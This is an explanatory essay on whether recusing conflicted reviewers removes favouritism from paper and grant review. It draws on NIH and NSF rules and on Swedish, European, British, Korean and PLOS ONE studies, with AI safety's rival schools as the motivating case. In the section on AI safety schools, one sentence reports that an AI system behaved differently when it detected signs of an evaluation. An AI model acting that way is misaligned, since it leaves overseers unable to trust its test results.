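# Whether recusing conflicted reviewers removes favouritism from AI safety paper and grant review

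## What recusal is meant to prevent, and three sources of favouritism

In peer review, journals, conferences and funders ask researchers to judge papers and grant proposals by others in their field, and use those judgments to decide what to publish or fund. The people best able to judge a piece of work often know its authors, so most of these institutions have rules on conflicts of interest. A reviewer has a conflict of interest when a personal, professional or financial tie gives them something to gain or lose from the decision. The usual response is recusal, which means the reviewer takes no part in scoring, discussing or voting on that paper or proposal but may still review others.

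Recusal is meant to prevent favouritism, which here means a higher score than the same work would get from reviewers chosen without regard to personal ties or intellectual camp, whatever the motive. A reviewer who has never met the authors can still show favouritism by thinking well of work that resembles the reviewer's own. This matters in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because the field is small and its researchers disagree about which approaches are worth pursuing. How much favouritism recusal can prevent there depends on where the favouritism comes from.

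### How review works and whom the rules remove

At a journal, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who write reports and recommend acceptance, minor revision, major revision or rejection. The authors may revise and resubmit, sometimes more than once, before the editor decides. Machine learning conferences follow a fixed timetable and handle far more papers at a time. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, described the process at NeurIPS, a leading conference whose 2014 programme they chaired. Each of the 1,678 submissions went to an area chair, who oversaw its review, and to at least three reviewers, who scored it on a ten-point scale. The area chairs and programme chairs then made the decisions in video calls.

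Grant reviewers judge a plan, so they have more to guess at. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, reviews applications at two levels, according to its orientation slides for reviewers (NIH, 2025). A panel of scientists first assesses scientific merit, then an advisory council recommends what to fund. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which covers most research grants with due dates from January 2025 on, panel members give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They also check that the team has the skills and resources it needs, and give an overall score that takes all of this into account.

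The conflict rule that NIH last updated on November 16, 2026 is typical. It applies to a reviewer who works at the same institution as a leading applicant, who has collaborated, published or sought a grant with a leading applicant in the past three years, or who was a leading applicant's adviser or trainee in the past ten. Ties through the reviewer's close family count as the reviewer's own. A letter of support for the application or an indirect financial interest of more than $10,000 is also a conflict. A reviewer with any of these conflicts may stay on the panel but "cannot access, review, discuss, or score" the application, and leaves the room while the others discuss it. Someone who has a major role in the application, or who would profit directly from it, cannot sit on the panel. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US public funder of research in most fields outside medicine, had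 a similar list in early 2026. Its *Potentially Disqualifying Conflicts of Interest* covers close relatives, current or former collaborators, and former doctoral students and advisers.

Under the NIH rule, "working in the same scientific area" generally does not count as a conflict. This is sensible, since a panel with nobody from the field could not judge the science, but it means that the rule does not cover intellectual sympathy. NIH does ask reviewers who doubt their own objectivity to speak to the official in charge. However, a reviewer who thinks a rival method is unsound will probably regard that as a scientific opinion rather than a bias to report.

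### Nepotism, taste and schools of thought

In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, a study of neuroscience papers, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) distinguished three reasons why reviewers might favour the work of people close to them. They defined closeness as co-authorship distance, the number of steps between two researchers in the network of joint papers. Co-authors are at distance 1, and co-authors of co-authors are at distance 2.

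Nepotism is favouritism for non-scientific reasons. A reviewer may want to advance a former student's career, or expect a collaborator to return the favour. Because nepotism breaks a norm and puts the reviewer's reputation at risk, it should be most common where the prize is large and competition is stiff. It should also be concentrated among reviewers with direct ties, since a stranger has little to gain. In a 1985 survey that Teplitskiy and colleagues cite, nearly 40% of applicants for US cancer research grants regarded the review system as an old boys' network, though the survey measured only applicants' beliefs. If favouritism comes from nepotism, recusal is the natural remedy, perhaps with some reviewer training.

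Favouritism may also come from the review criteria. Reviewers usually have to judge whether work is novel and important as well as correct, and they judge novelty and importance by taste. One evaluator on a funding panel told the sociologist Michèle Lamont that "excellence is in some ways ... what looks most like you". People who are close in a social network tend to have similar tastes, so this kind of favouritism should weaken gradually with social distance and should also affect reviewers who have no direct tie. The gradual decline is more an expectation than a finding, because there is little quantitative evidence on how scientific tastes are distributed. The remedy is to judge technical quality separately from importance, or not to judge importance at all. NIH partly does this by giving each its own score, which shows when a reviewer's enthusiasm is based only on importance, but both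 still affect the overall score.

Schools of thought are groups of researchers within one field who share views on contested questions and on which methods give valid results. Members of different schools can disagree even about whether a piece of work is correct. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite geologists' slow acceptance of continental drift. The quantitative evidence was widely known, but how far geologists trusted it depended on which part of the world they studied. They also cite a physics grants committee where one member saw that every report on a proposal came from the same camp, called the referees a "mutual admiration society" and asked for more reports. As that request suggests, if reviewers favour their own school, a fair panel needs members from several schools.

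If favouritism comes from shared taste or shared school, then among reviewers with no direct tie, those at distance 2 should be kinder than those further away. If it comes from nepotism, there should be little difference between them. Taste and school can be told apart where reviewers judge validity alone, because favouritism due to taste should shrink there while favouritism due to school should persist. Teplitskiy and colleagues chose the journal PLOS ONE because it tells reviewers to judge only validity, and they concluded that recusing close colleagues would not be enough to remove the bias. Older studies point the same way, since reviewers who rate methods separately from significance agree no more about methods than about significance. That is hard to explain if correctness is easier to judge.

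Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025), in *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, found that reviewers' differing viewpoints raise uncertainty about a paper, and that editors respond by siding with the most negative reviewer. If an editor does this, recruiting reviewers from rival schools could give each school a veto over the others. Whether that remedy works therefore depends on how the editor or funder combines the reports as well as on who writes them.

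### A simple model of a review score

It helps to write the parts of a score separately:

score = quality + tie bonus + school bonus + noise

Quality is the average score the work would get from reviewers chosen without regard to ties or school. The tie bonus is what a reviewer adds because of a personal, professional or financial connection. The school bonus is what a reviewer adds because the work fits the views or shared tastes of a school they belong to along with the authors. Noise is everything else, including mood, haste and individual taste. Recusal removes the tie bonus but leaves the school bonus in place unless the replacement reviewer comes from a different school.

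In this example, a proposal has a quality of 6.0 on a ten-point scale, and the tie bonus and school bonus have invented values of 1.5 and 0.9. Noise is zero, and a reviewer from outside the school adds nothing, though a real rival might well subtract something. One member of the three-person panel shares the applicants' school but has no tie to them, and another belongs to a different school. The table shows how the average score depends on who the third reviewer is.

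| Who holds the third seat | The three scores | Average | Excess over quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent co-author, same school | 8.4, 6.9, 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| No tie, same school | 6.9, 6.9, 6.0 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| No tie, different school | 6.0, 6.9, 6.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 |

Now suppose a competing proposal has quality 6.5 and its three reviewers have no ties to the applicants and don't share a school with them, so it scores 6.5. The weaker proposal beats it with the co-author on the panel, and still beats it if the co-author is recused and replaced by someone from the same school. The weaker proposal loses only if the replacement comes from a different school. The NIH rule would allow either replacement.

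Cortes and Lawrence used this additive form to correct NeurIPS scores for harsh and lenient reviewers. They split each score into a part common to all reviewers of the paper, an offset for the individual reviewer, and a remainder particular to that reviewer's view of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. With the offset removed, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share. This is consistent with the results when the conference sent 166 papers through two independent committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of the papers, and each accepted only about half of those the other had accepted.

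These estimates suggest why a school bonus would be hard to detect. A variance of 1.27 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 1.1 points for one reviewer, or 0.65 points for the average of three. An excess of 0.6 points, as in the middle row of the table, would be hard to distinguish from noise in a single decision, but it would remain as the noise averaged out over hundreds of decisions. If every reviewer of a paper belongs to its authors' school, they all add the bonus, and a model like Cortes and Lawrence's would count it as part of the paper's quality. Agreement among reviewers is therefore poor evidence that a panel is free of favouritism.

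The example also assumes that the replacement can judge the work as well as the recused reviewer. A specialist in the topic may make smaller errors than an outsider, so recusal could lower the tie bonus but raise the noise.

### The schools of AI safety

Agent foundations researchers seek mathematical theories of rational agents before trying to align real systems, that is, to make them act as people intend. One of their topics is embedded agency, which *Expert Survey* (2025) lists among the field's research priorities. It concerns how an agent can reason about itself when it is part of the world it reasons about. Empirical alignment researchers experiment on present machine-learning systems, for instance by changing how a model is trained and measuring whether it misbehaves less. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is going on inside a trained model. AI ethics is more a rival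 tradition than a branch of AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe it as concerned with fairness, accountability and the harms that AI systems already do, whereas AI safety has emphasised technical guarantees and long-term existential risk.

These labels are rough. Many researchers fit more than one, and researchers under the same label can differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts six orientations within interpretability alone, each with its own goals and assumptions. Researchers with the "pragmatic" orientation will use methods that do not look inside the model if those methods serve the longer-term aim.

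The schools differ on what would count as evidence that an AI system is safe. Some papers prove a theorem about an idealised agent and report no experiment. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that about 10% of the papers it selected presented theoretical algorithms with analytical proofs, often without an empirical test. A reviewer from agent foundations can treat such a proof as the result, while one from empirical alignment may doubt that any real system satisfies its assumptions and mark the paper down for lacking data.

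Suppose a paper shows that a new training method makes a current model behave better in tests. The empirical reviewer has the data they wanted. The agent-foundations reviewer may think that good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about far more capable ones. An interpretability researcher may ask what changed inside the model, and has a reason to ask. *Understanding AI from the Inside* discusses a system that behaved differently when it picked up signs of an evaluation, which made its test results harder to interpret. But researchers disagree about how much to rely on evidence from inside a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judged interpretability to be very far from providing the confidence that a major part of a safety case would need. A reviewer from AI ethics might object to the test itself, and ask whose values it encodes and who is harmed when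 the system is in use.

These are all judgements about the science, and none would be a conflict of interest under the NIH rule. They could still change a score as much as a friendship would.

### Why a small field has more of both

Scientists tend to work on specialised topics in small, dense clusters, and the most relevant reviewers for a paper usually come from its authors' own cluster. A small field may have only one such cluster for a given topic. Roytburg and Miller counted AI safety researchers in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They found 1,233 authors with at least two papers on safety or ethics whose work, by a keyword measure, was purely on safety, and another 2,328 who mixed the two subjects. The count leaves out preprints, so it is only a rough guide to the pool of reviewers. But it covers every specialty in the field, so far fewer people will be able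 to judge a particular proposal.

In an invented example, 60 people are qualified to review a proposal, and 25 of them are recent co-authors, colleagues or former students of the applicants. Recusal leaves 35 reviewers. If the specialty grew up around one school of thought, most of those 35 will belong to it, because they learned the same methods from the same few groups. In a field with 2,000 qualified reviewers, losing 25 would hardly matter, and an editor could easily find people from several schools.

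The size of the school matters as well as the size of the field. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that prominent researchers train and publish with more people, and so build larger schools. An editor who selects reviewers purely for expertise is therefore likely to draw them from a large school, which helps its members, while authors from a small school will more often face outsiders. If that pattern holds in AI safety, work from a small school would be at a disadvantage even if every reviewer were honest and none had a tie.

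Public funders have already run into the shortage of reviewers. In February 2026, the leadership of the National Science Foundation said it had difficulty finding reviewers for small research communities and rapidly developing technologies, and planned to start by revising its conflict-of-interest policy (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). AI safety fits both descriptions. The federal regulation on NIH review (govinfo) requires recusal even for the appearance of a conflict, but allows a waiver if the review would otherwise be "difficult or impractical" and the reviewer's participation would not impair its integrity. Such a waiver brings back a knowledgeable reviewer, but may also bring back the tie bonus.

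## Swedish medical fellowships: scores after the conflicted reviewer stepped aside

In 1995 the Swedish Medical Research Council had 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Its rules barred committee members from scoring anyone they had ties to. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) analysed the scores given by the other members. This comes close to a direct test of recusal, because any favouritism in those scores remained despite the rule.

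Eleven committees each covered one research field, and five reviewers rated each applicant. Each reviewer scored the applicant's scientific competence, the relevance of the proposal and the quality of its methods from 0 to 4. The council multiplied each reviewer's three scores together, averaged the products and ranked the applicants within each committee. Usually one to three of the top-ranked applicants in a committee won a fellowship.

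The council at first refused to release the scores. Wennerås and Wold appealed, because Swedish law gives individuals access to public bodies' documents unless a secrecy exemption applies, and an administrative court ruled in their favour in 1995. As far as they knew, nobody had studied the actual score sheets of a large group of applicants before.

### The bonus from the other members

Applicants with a tie to a committee member had stronger publication records on average, so they would have scored higher even under fair review. To allow for this, Wennerås and Wold measured each applicant's productivity in six ways. They counted papers, citations during 1994, and "impact points", each for all of the applicant's papers and for first-author papers only. A paper's impact points equal its journal's impact factor, which is the average number of citations the journal's papers receive in a year.

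They then estimated how the competence score depended on productivity and on whether the applicant had a tie to a committee member. They also controlled for gender, nationality, education, field, university, committee, postdoctoral experience abroad and letters of recommendation. Three of the six productivity measures gave a statistically significant model. The best of these used total impact points and explained 47% of the variation in scores.

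In that model, applicants affiliated with a committee member scored 0.22 points higher for competence than equally productive, unaffiliated applicants of the same sex. The other two models gave 0.20 and 0.23. An unaffiliated applicant would have needed 67 extra impact points to make up the difference, equivalent to more than 20 additional papers in a good specialist journal. The average applicant had 40 impact points in total. Men had a similar advantage of 0.21 points over women.

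The average competence score was about 2.35, so the affiliation bonus was roughly 9% of the average. Because the council multiplied the three scores, a 9% rise in one raises the final score by 9%, even if the tie had no effect on the other two.

The committees' own records noted each tie, and the member concerned could not take part in scoring that applicant. The bonus therefore came from members with no declared tie. Wennerås and Wold concluded that these "neutral" members had "compensated by raising their scores", but their regression shows only that the scores were higher than productivity would predict, not why. Because the conflicted members gave no scores, the study measures the bonus that remained after recusal but not how much recusal removed. Wennerås and Wold describe a rule against scoring and don't say whether conflicted members also left the room.

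The result also depends on only about 14 applicants who had a tie, about 12% of the women and 13% of the men. The 95% confidence interval for the bonus is 29 to 105 impact points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### The same council in 2004

Sandström and Hällsten (2008), in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review*, repeated the analysis with grant applications from the council's 2004 round. They adjusted the scores for differences between committees and the publication measures for differences between fields, since a good record in one specialty may look weak in another. They also tested whether the effect of a tie depended on the applicant's gender. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer received a bonus of about 15%, which can't be compared directly with the earlier 9% because the two studies scaled the scores differently. Mom, Sandström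 and van den Besselaar (2018), in *Does cronyism affect grant application success?*, describe the 15% bonus as enough to get an otherwise average applicant funded.

In the meantime, the council had changed how it judged applicants. A co-author of the 1997 study said that it had "changed drastically" within two years, according to The Irish Times' *Bias against women forced Swedes to revise criteria for research positions*. It had set strict guidelines for evaluation, and women and men were now winning grants in similar proportions. Its handling of conflicts of interest seems to have changed less. Sandstrom (2011) notes that both studies used the same definition of a conflict, which relied on members reporting their own conflicts for the committee's records.

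The gender result reversed between the two studies. In 2004 women leading a project received a bonus of about 10% over men, while applicants with ties to reviewers still received a bonus. The reforms seem to have dealt with the bias against women, which they targeted, but not with favouritism. The two studies covered different kinds of award, however, so the comparison is loose.

### Why a neutral colleague might be generous

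A committee member may score a colleague's applicant generously to avoid offending someone they will have to work with again. The member may also expect the same favour when one of their former students applies. Both motives depend on reviewers knowing about the tie and continuing to meet, so they are less likely to affect reviews at a journal like PLOS ONE, where reviewers write separate reports.

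Deference could also explain the bonus without any such bargain. Reviewers may sincerely believe that anyone a respected colleague has taken on must be good, or they may adopt an opinion that the colleague voiced before stepping aside. The colleague may also have had no influence, and the other members may have favoured the applicant because they belong to the same school of thought. Or the affiliated applicants may have been better in ways that publication records miss, which is the only one of these explanations that would make the bonus deserved.

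The 1997 data cannot separate these explanations. Wennerås and Wold answered the objection that affiliated applicants belonged to a well-trained elite by noting that the bonus came on top of the points these applicants had earned for productivity. Measured productivity therefore cannot fully explain the bonus. However, all the applicants had finished their doctorates within the previous five years, and a short publication record is a noisy guide to ability. Controlling for field removes broad differences between specialties, but not the effect of views shared within a specialty. One test for an exchange of favours is whether the bonus shrinks when a member is about to leave the committee, but a single round of applications cannot show that.

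Academic promotions in Spain provide some evidence against unmeasured quality as an explanation. *The determinants of academic career advancement* (2018) reports an earlier study in which successful candidates with strong links to their evaluators performed worse both before and after promotion. If evaluators had been recognising hidden talent, these candidates should have performed better after promotion. But promotion differs from a fellowship award, and the Spanish result concerns evaluators' own contacts more than their colleagues' contacts.

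Interviews with grant reviewers make deference and informal lobbying more plausible. In *'Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?'* (2017), Coveney, Herbert and colleagues interviewed members and observers of two experimental panels, most of whom also knew the panels of Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. One reviewer called it "a bit of a myth" that a panel produces six or seven independent scores, because people defer to whoever presents the application. Another described members who had to leave the room telling others over coffee how to treat a grant. In that reviewer's example, the member asked others to sink the application, so a recused reviewer's influence can also hurt an applicant.

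In the same interviews, several reviewers complained that the conflict rules often sent out the only people who understood a proposal, and thought that the proposal then almost inevitably did badly. These are recollections, with no scores to check them against. But if the Swedish committees also lost expertise when a member stepped aside, and this lowered applicants' scores, then the favouritism was larger than the measured bonus.

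### Later studies in Europe and South Korea

Mom and colleagues studied a much bigger sample of 2,916 applicants to the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across Europe. All had applied for starting grants, which go to early-career researchers. The study looked for panellists who worked at the applicant's host institution, where the grant would be used. It assumed that these panellists left the room during the discussion, as is customary. The table gives success rates, with the number of applicants in brackets.

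| Field | No panellist from the applicant's institutions | Panellist from the host institution |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 12.7% (828) | 24.2% (91) |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 11.4% (1,140) | 10.7% (131) |
| Social sciences and humanities | 8.8% (625) | 12.2% (49) |
| All fields | 11.2% (2,593) | 15.5% (271) |

The overall gap of 4.3 percentage points is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not chance. It may still reflect the applicants' quality, since strong applicants go to strong institutions, which also supply panellists. Mom and colleagues tried to rule this out in the life sciences, where winners with a nearby panellist had published less than the other winners and much less than the best rejected applicants. The comparison with rejected applicants is weak because those applicants were picked for their high performance. The comparison among winners is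 fairer, but only about 22 winners had a nearby panellist, and they had better-rated research networks than the others. The results of a follow-up, *Do interests affect grant application success?* (2022), fit either favouritism or a difference in quality, depending on how one defines the best researchers.

Some applicants planned to leave an institution that had someone on the panel. If shared views or unmeasured quality explained the advantage, these applicants should have had some of it too, whereas a panellist protecting the institution's interests would have had reason to oppose them. Their success rate was below average at 7.7%, but that is 4 successes among 52 applicants, when about 6 would be expected at the rate for applicants without a nearby panellist. The difference is much too small to show which explanation is right.

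A British study, by contrast, found no clear sign of favouritism. Banal-Estañol, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Similar-to-me effects in the grant application process*, examined 7,189 applications made between 2000 and 2007 to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder. Its conflicted panellists leave the meeting while the others discuss the application. Having a panellist from the same university raised the chance of success by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, against an overall success rate of 30%. Banal-Estañol and colleagues concluded that the funder handles conflicts adequately. This is the best evidence that recusal can work, but two people at one university may never have met, and including such pairs would make any effect of real ties look smaller.

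The British and ERC results may conflict less than they seem to. The British sample consists of applications involving academic engineers, and the ERC data show no advantage in physical sciences and engineering either. Both Swedish studies were in medicine, and the ERC advantage is largest in the life sciences. Mom and colleagues suggest that nepotism has more scope where researchers agree less about what good science is, which would put AI safety at greater risk. They did not test this explanation, and it does not obviously account for the larger effect in the life sciences than in the social sciences.

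The British panels favoured applicants who resembled them, even where institutional ties made no difference, and recusal could not have prevented this. When a panel's members mostly did basic research, a team whose work was one standard deviation more applied was 2.4 percentage points less likely to succeed. The same difference had no significant effect when the panel's members mostly did applied research.

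In a South Korean study, by comparison, reviewers scored applicants they had ties to. *Impact of Alumni Connections on Peer Review Ratings and Selection Success Rate* covers 8,402 proposals from 2007 to 2011, each with three evaluators. Evaluators tended to give higher scores to graduates of their own university. Recusing them would have removed those scores, but we cannot tell from the study whether their colleagues would then have raised their own scores to compensate.

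*Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026), the largest recent study, controls much better for unmeasured quality because it compares the scores that different panellists gave to the same proposal, adjusting for how lenient each panellist was in general. It used all 37,073 ERC applications from 2019 to 2023. Reviewers who shared both citizenship and country of work with the applicant gave first-round project scores 0.164 points higher on a five-point scale, or 16% of a standard deviation. The ERC bars reviewers from judging anyone they have collaborated with in the past five years, but it allows them to judge applicants of their own nationality.

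Shared taste does not seem to explain the result. The estimates barely moved when Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub controlled for joint publications, common co-authors, shared topics and how closely the proposal resembled the reviewer's own papers. Compatriots' better knowledge of an applicant does not seem to explain it either. Better-informed reviewers should give more very low scores as well as more very high ones, but the compatriots gave only more high scores.

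This strengthens the general case that recusal leaves social favouritism in place, but it doesn't confirm the Swedish result. The method compares reviewers of the same proposal, so if all the remaining panellists gave a colleague's applicant a bonus, it would count that bonus as quality, as Cortes and Lawrence's model would. Whole-panel decisions might reveal such a bonus. Having one more panellist who shares the applicant's country and citizenship is associated with a chance of funding 1.0 percentage points higher, against a baseline of 14.2%. But each proposal gets only one panel decision at each stage, so stronger proposals might have gone to panels with more compatriots.

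Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub suggest randomly assigning proposals to independent sub-panels with different members. A funder could adapt this to test recusal by sending the same proposal to two sub-panels, one of which includes the applicant's colleague, who steps aside. If the sub-panels were otherwise alike, a higher average score from the colleague's sub-panel would be favouritism that recusal had failed to remove.

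## Neuroscience papers at PLOS ONE: favouritism among reviewers with no direct tie

Deference to colleagues should matter less at a journal than it may have on the Swedish committees. Teplitskiy and colleagues examined whether closeness still affects scores there, and whether the effect extends beyond the direct ties that recusal removes. They obtained the complete review histories of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012, with 24,022 reviews in all. The more detailed figures come from the preprint, but the abstract of the Research Policy version, *The sociology of scientific validity* (2018), gives the same number of manuscripts and the same main result.

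### A journal that asks only whether the work is sound

PLOS ONE asks reviewers to judge validity and not importance, so their tastes should matter less there. Nepotism should also be rarer, because the journal is online only, with no page limit, and accepting one author's paper doesn't keep another's out. It eventually accepted 73% of the neuroscience manuscripts. But disagreement about what counts as valid should affect scores as much as it does elsewhere.

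Some neuroscientists think the field's focus on single neurons misses behaviour that emerges only when networks of neurons interact. Neuroscientists also disagree about how far findings in mice hold for humans, and there is a divide between experimentalists and computational modellers.

Reviewers recommended rejection, major revision, minor revision or acceptance, which Teplitskiy and colleagues scored from 1 to 4. First-round scores averaged 2.24, with a standard deviation of 0.86. PLOS ONE drops the soft criteria of novelty and importance, so if reviewers usually disagree because their tastes differ, its reviewers should have agreed more than most. That doesn't seem to have happened. Their inter-rater reliability, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.19. Teplitskiy and colleagues compare this with an average of 0.17 in an analysis of 48 earlier studies.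 The intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was also 0.19 at PLOS ONE, but averaged 0.34 in the earlier studies. Low agreement alone does not show that there are rival schools, since hasty or idiosyncratic reviewing would also produce it.

### Measuring closeness

Teplitskiy and colleagues had no data on the reviewers' scientific views, so they used co-authorship distance as a stand-in for both personal ties and shared views. They used Scopus, a database of academic publications, to find the co-authors of every author, reviewer and editor, and built a network of 1.8 million people. A reviewer's distance from a manuscript is the number of co-authorship links between the reviewer and the manuscript's closest author. A reviewer who once published with the head of the laboratory is at distance 1, even if they don't know the student who did the experiments.

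The network is incomplete at longer distances because Scopus limited the number of searches. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 should be right, but some pairs who seem to be four or more steps apart are closer than that, so Teplitskiy and colleagues grouped everyone at distance 3 or more as "3+". The average and spread of the distances imply that about 8% of reviews (more than 1,000) came from co-authors, 24% from reviewers at distance 2 and 68% from the 3+ group. Unlike the Swedish data, the PLOS ONE data therefore include the scores that a recusal rule would have removed.

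Co-authorship distance also matches authors' expectations about who will like their work. PLOS ONE asked authors at the time to suggest reviewers, and they had suggested more than half of the co-authors who ended up reviewing their papers. The more distant a reviewer was, the less likely the authors were to have suggested them.

Scopus lists co-authors from a person's whole career, so the measure can count pairs who first published together after the review. In a random sample of 100 links, about 23 did not yet exist in 2012. Some of these pairs were probably already working together, since a joint paper can take years to appear, but others may not have known each other then.

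### Scores from reviewers of the same manuscript

Across all the manuscripts, reviewers' first-round scores were 0.195 points higher for each step closer they were to the authors. That figure reflects both favouritism and how editors assign papers. Close reviewers may receive better papers, or papers that fit into an established line of work, which editors find easier to assign. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore compared reviewers of the same manuscript, as Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub later did with grant proposals.

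The bonus then fell to 0.088 points per step, which suggests that more than half of the original figure reflected differences between manuscripts. Controlling for each reviewer's citation record and number of co-authors raised it slightly to 0.107, which is reported as about 0.11 in the abstract.

A bonus of 0.107 is about a tenth of the gap between adjacent recommendations. Closeness and the controls together explained less than 1% of the variation among reviewers of the same manuscript, so most of the disagreement was unrelated to the co-authorship network. The effect looks larger in rejections. Teplitskiy and colleagues' model predicts that co-authors recommend rejection 7.1% of the time and the most distant reviewers 20.4%. That difference would matter a good deal if editors tend to side with the most negative reviewer, as Smith and colleagues found.

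### What recusing co-authors would leave

Another version of the regression estimated each distance separately. Reviewers at distance 2 scored a manuscript 0.144 points lower than co-authors did, and those in the 3+ group scored it 0.232 points lower. Reviewers at distance 2 were therefore 0.088 points more generous than the 3+ group. (The preprint's text misprints this as 0.88.) If PLOS ONE had recused all co-authors, the gap between the nearest and farthest reviewers would have fallen from 0.232 to 0.088 points, leaving 38% of it.

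The preprint also reports raw differences between reviewers of the same manuscript. Co-authors gave scores 0.42 points higher than reviewers at distance 3 or more, and reviewers at distance 2 gave scores 0.09 points higher, so by this comparison recusal would leave 21% of the gap. Teplitskiy and colleagues don't explain why the raw gap for co-authors is nearly twice the regression estimate. One reason may be that the raw figure comes only from manuscripts that had both a co-author and a reviewer at distance 3 or more, whereas the regression also uses manuscripts that had a co-author and a reviewer at distance 2.

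These percentages describe the most extreme pair of reviewers. Favouritism across the whole journal also depends on how many reviews come from each distance, and reviewers at distance 2 wrote about three times as many as co-authors did. Relative to the 3+ group, the regression implies an average excess of 0.040 points per review, of which 0.018 comes from co-authors and 0.021 from reviewers at distance 2. If the journal recused the co-authors and replaced them with reviewers from the other two groups in their existing proportions, the average excess would fall only to 0.023 points, or 59% of its current level.

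| Comparison | Co-authors' excess over 3+ | Distance 2's excess over 3+ | Share of the widest gap left by recusal | Share of the average excess left by recusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with controls | 0.232 | 0.088 | 38% | 59% |
| Raw same-manuscript differences | 0.42 | 0.09 | 21% | 43% |

If recusal rules out an author's co-author as a reviewer, the editor may well choose the next closest expert. If every replacement were at distance 2 (a co-author of a co-author), 71% of the average excess in the regression would remain.

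All these shares are uncertain. The preprint gives no margin of error for the gap between distance 2 and the 3+ group, but the published standard errors allow a rough estimate, because the single estimate of 0.107 per step is in effect a weighted average of the two separate gaps. The gap of 0.088 has a standard error of about 0.04, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true value could be between about 0.02 and 0.16. The 38% share could be between about 10% and 70%.

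Pooling the distant reviewers probably understates the remaining favouritism, because the baseline already includes some if reviewers at distance 3 are kinder than complete strangers. The calculation also assumes a stricter rule on co-authors than most institutions have. It excludes anyone who has ever published with an author, while the NIH rule goes back only three years. However, the NIH rule also excludes people at the same institution, some of whom will be at distance 2 or more.

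Nobody measured the manuscripts' true quality, so the gaps do not show whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh. Close reviewers may also have known relevant things that were not in the manuscript, such as how careful the laboratory is. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that this matters less for a finished manuscript than for a grant proposal, since a manuscript should contain everything a reviewer needs. That seems right, but reviewers still have to trust much that they cannot check, so part of the bonus may have been deserved.

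### Nepotism or schools of thought

Teplitskiy and colleagues concluded that schools of thought play a major part in this favouritism, and perhaps the main one. They call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, and give three arguments for this conclusion.

One argument against nepotism is that it has little to offer at PLOS ONE, where authors do not compete for places. But a favour may also seem more harmless there, because a reviewer can help a friend get published without taking a place from anyone else. The journal's instructions don't fully prevent reviewers from judging by taste either. Teplitskiy and colleagues accept that some reviewers may have ignored them, and a reviewer who finds a paper dull may look harder for faults in its methods. The setting makes nepotism and taste less likely, but it doesn't rule out either.

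Another argument against the nepotism explanation comes from experiments in which journals hid authors' names from reviewers. If reviewers were helping their friends, hiding the names should make a clear difference, but these experiments have not consistently found even small effects. PLOS ONE's reviewers could see the names, so its data cannot show how they would have judged the papers with the names hidden. Teplitskiy and colleagues also acknowledge that reviewers may guess who wrote a paper, in which case hiding the names would not have prevented nepotism.

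Authors' names clearly affect reviews in some settings. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a field experiment in which reviewers judged a finance manuscript. Of those who saw only an unknown author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 23% of those who saw only a Nobel laureate's. The difference reflects fame rather than friendship, but it makes it harder to believe that hiding names has no effect.

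*The "invisible hand" of peer review* (Dondio, Casnici and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence for the schools explanation. It examined 2,232 pairs of authors and referees at an interdisciplinary journal that hides authors' names, and found that referees were more positive about authors within three steps of them in the co-authorship network. Shared views would produce this pattern even if no referee recognised an author, but recognition could also explain it, since referees are probably best at recognising the work of people close to them.

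*Science Utopia?* (2026) describes a simulation that could better distinguish these possibilities. AI reviewers at different distances from an author judge the same paper first without names, then with names, and then with their relationship to the author stated. A preference that appears without names would suggest shared views, while one that appears only when the reviewer learns of the relationship would suggest nepotism. Language models may not behave like human reviewers, but a journal could run the first two conditions with people.

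The most important argument against nepotism as the explanation is that reviewers at distance 2 gave higher scores than those in the 3+ group, whereas nepotism predicts little difference between them. Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that the drop in scores from distance 2 to 3+ was statistically indistinguishable from the drop from co-authors to distance 2.

They did not publish the test behind this claim, but the method used for the margin of error above gives a rough version of it. The two steps are 0.144 and 0.088, and the difference of 0.056 has a standard error of about 0.08. So the data are consistent with two equal steps, but also with a first step 0.2 points larger than the second. The study had too few reviews from co-authors to tell a smooth decline from a sharp drop. Because it pools distances of 3 or more, it also can't show whether favouritism keeps declining beyond distance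 2.

In the later rounds of review, the pattern looks more like nepotism. Co-authors scored a manuscript 0.30 points higher than reviewers at distance 2, who scored it no higher than those further away did. If the first round had shown the same pattern, recusing co-authors would remove nearly all the favouritism. Teplitskiy and colleagues give the later rounds less weight for two good reasons: reviewers could see one another's reports, and their task was now partly to check whether the authors had dealt with earlier criticism. A reviewer from a rival school might object to the methods in the first round and be satisfied by the second, while a friend stays generous throughout.

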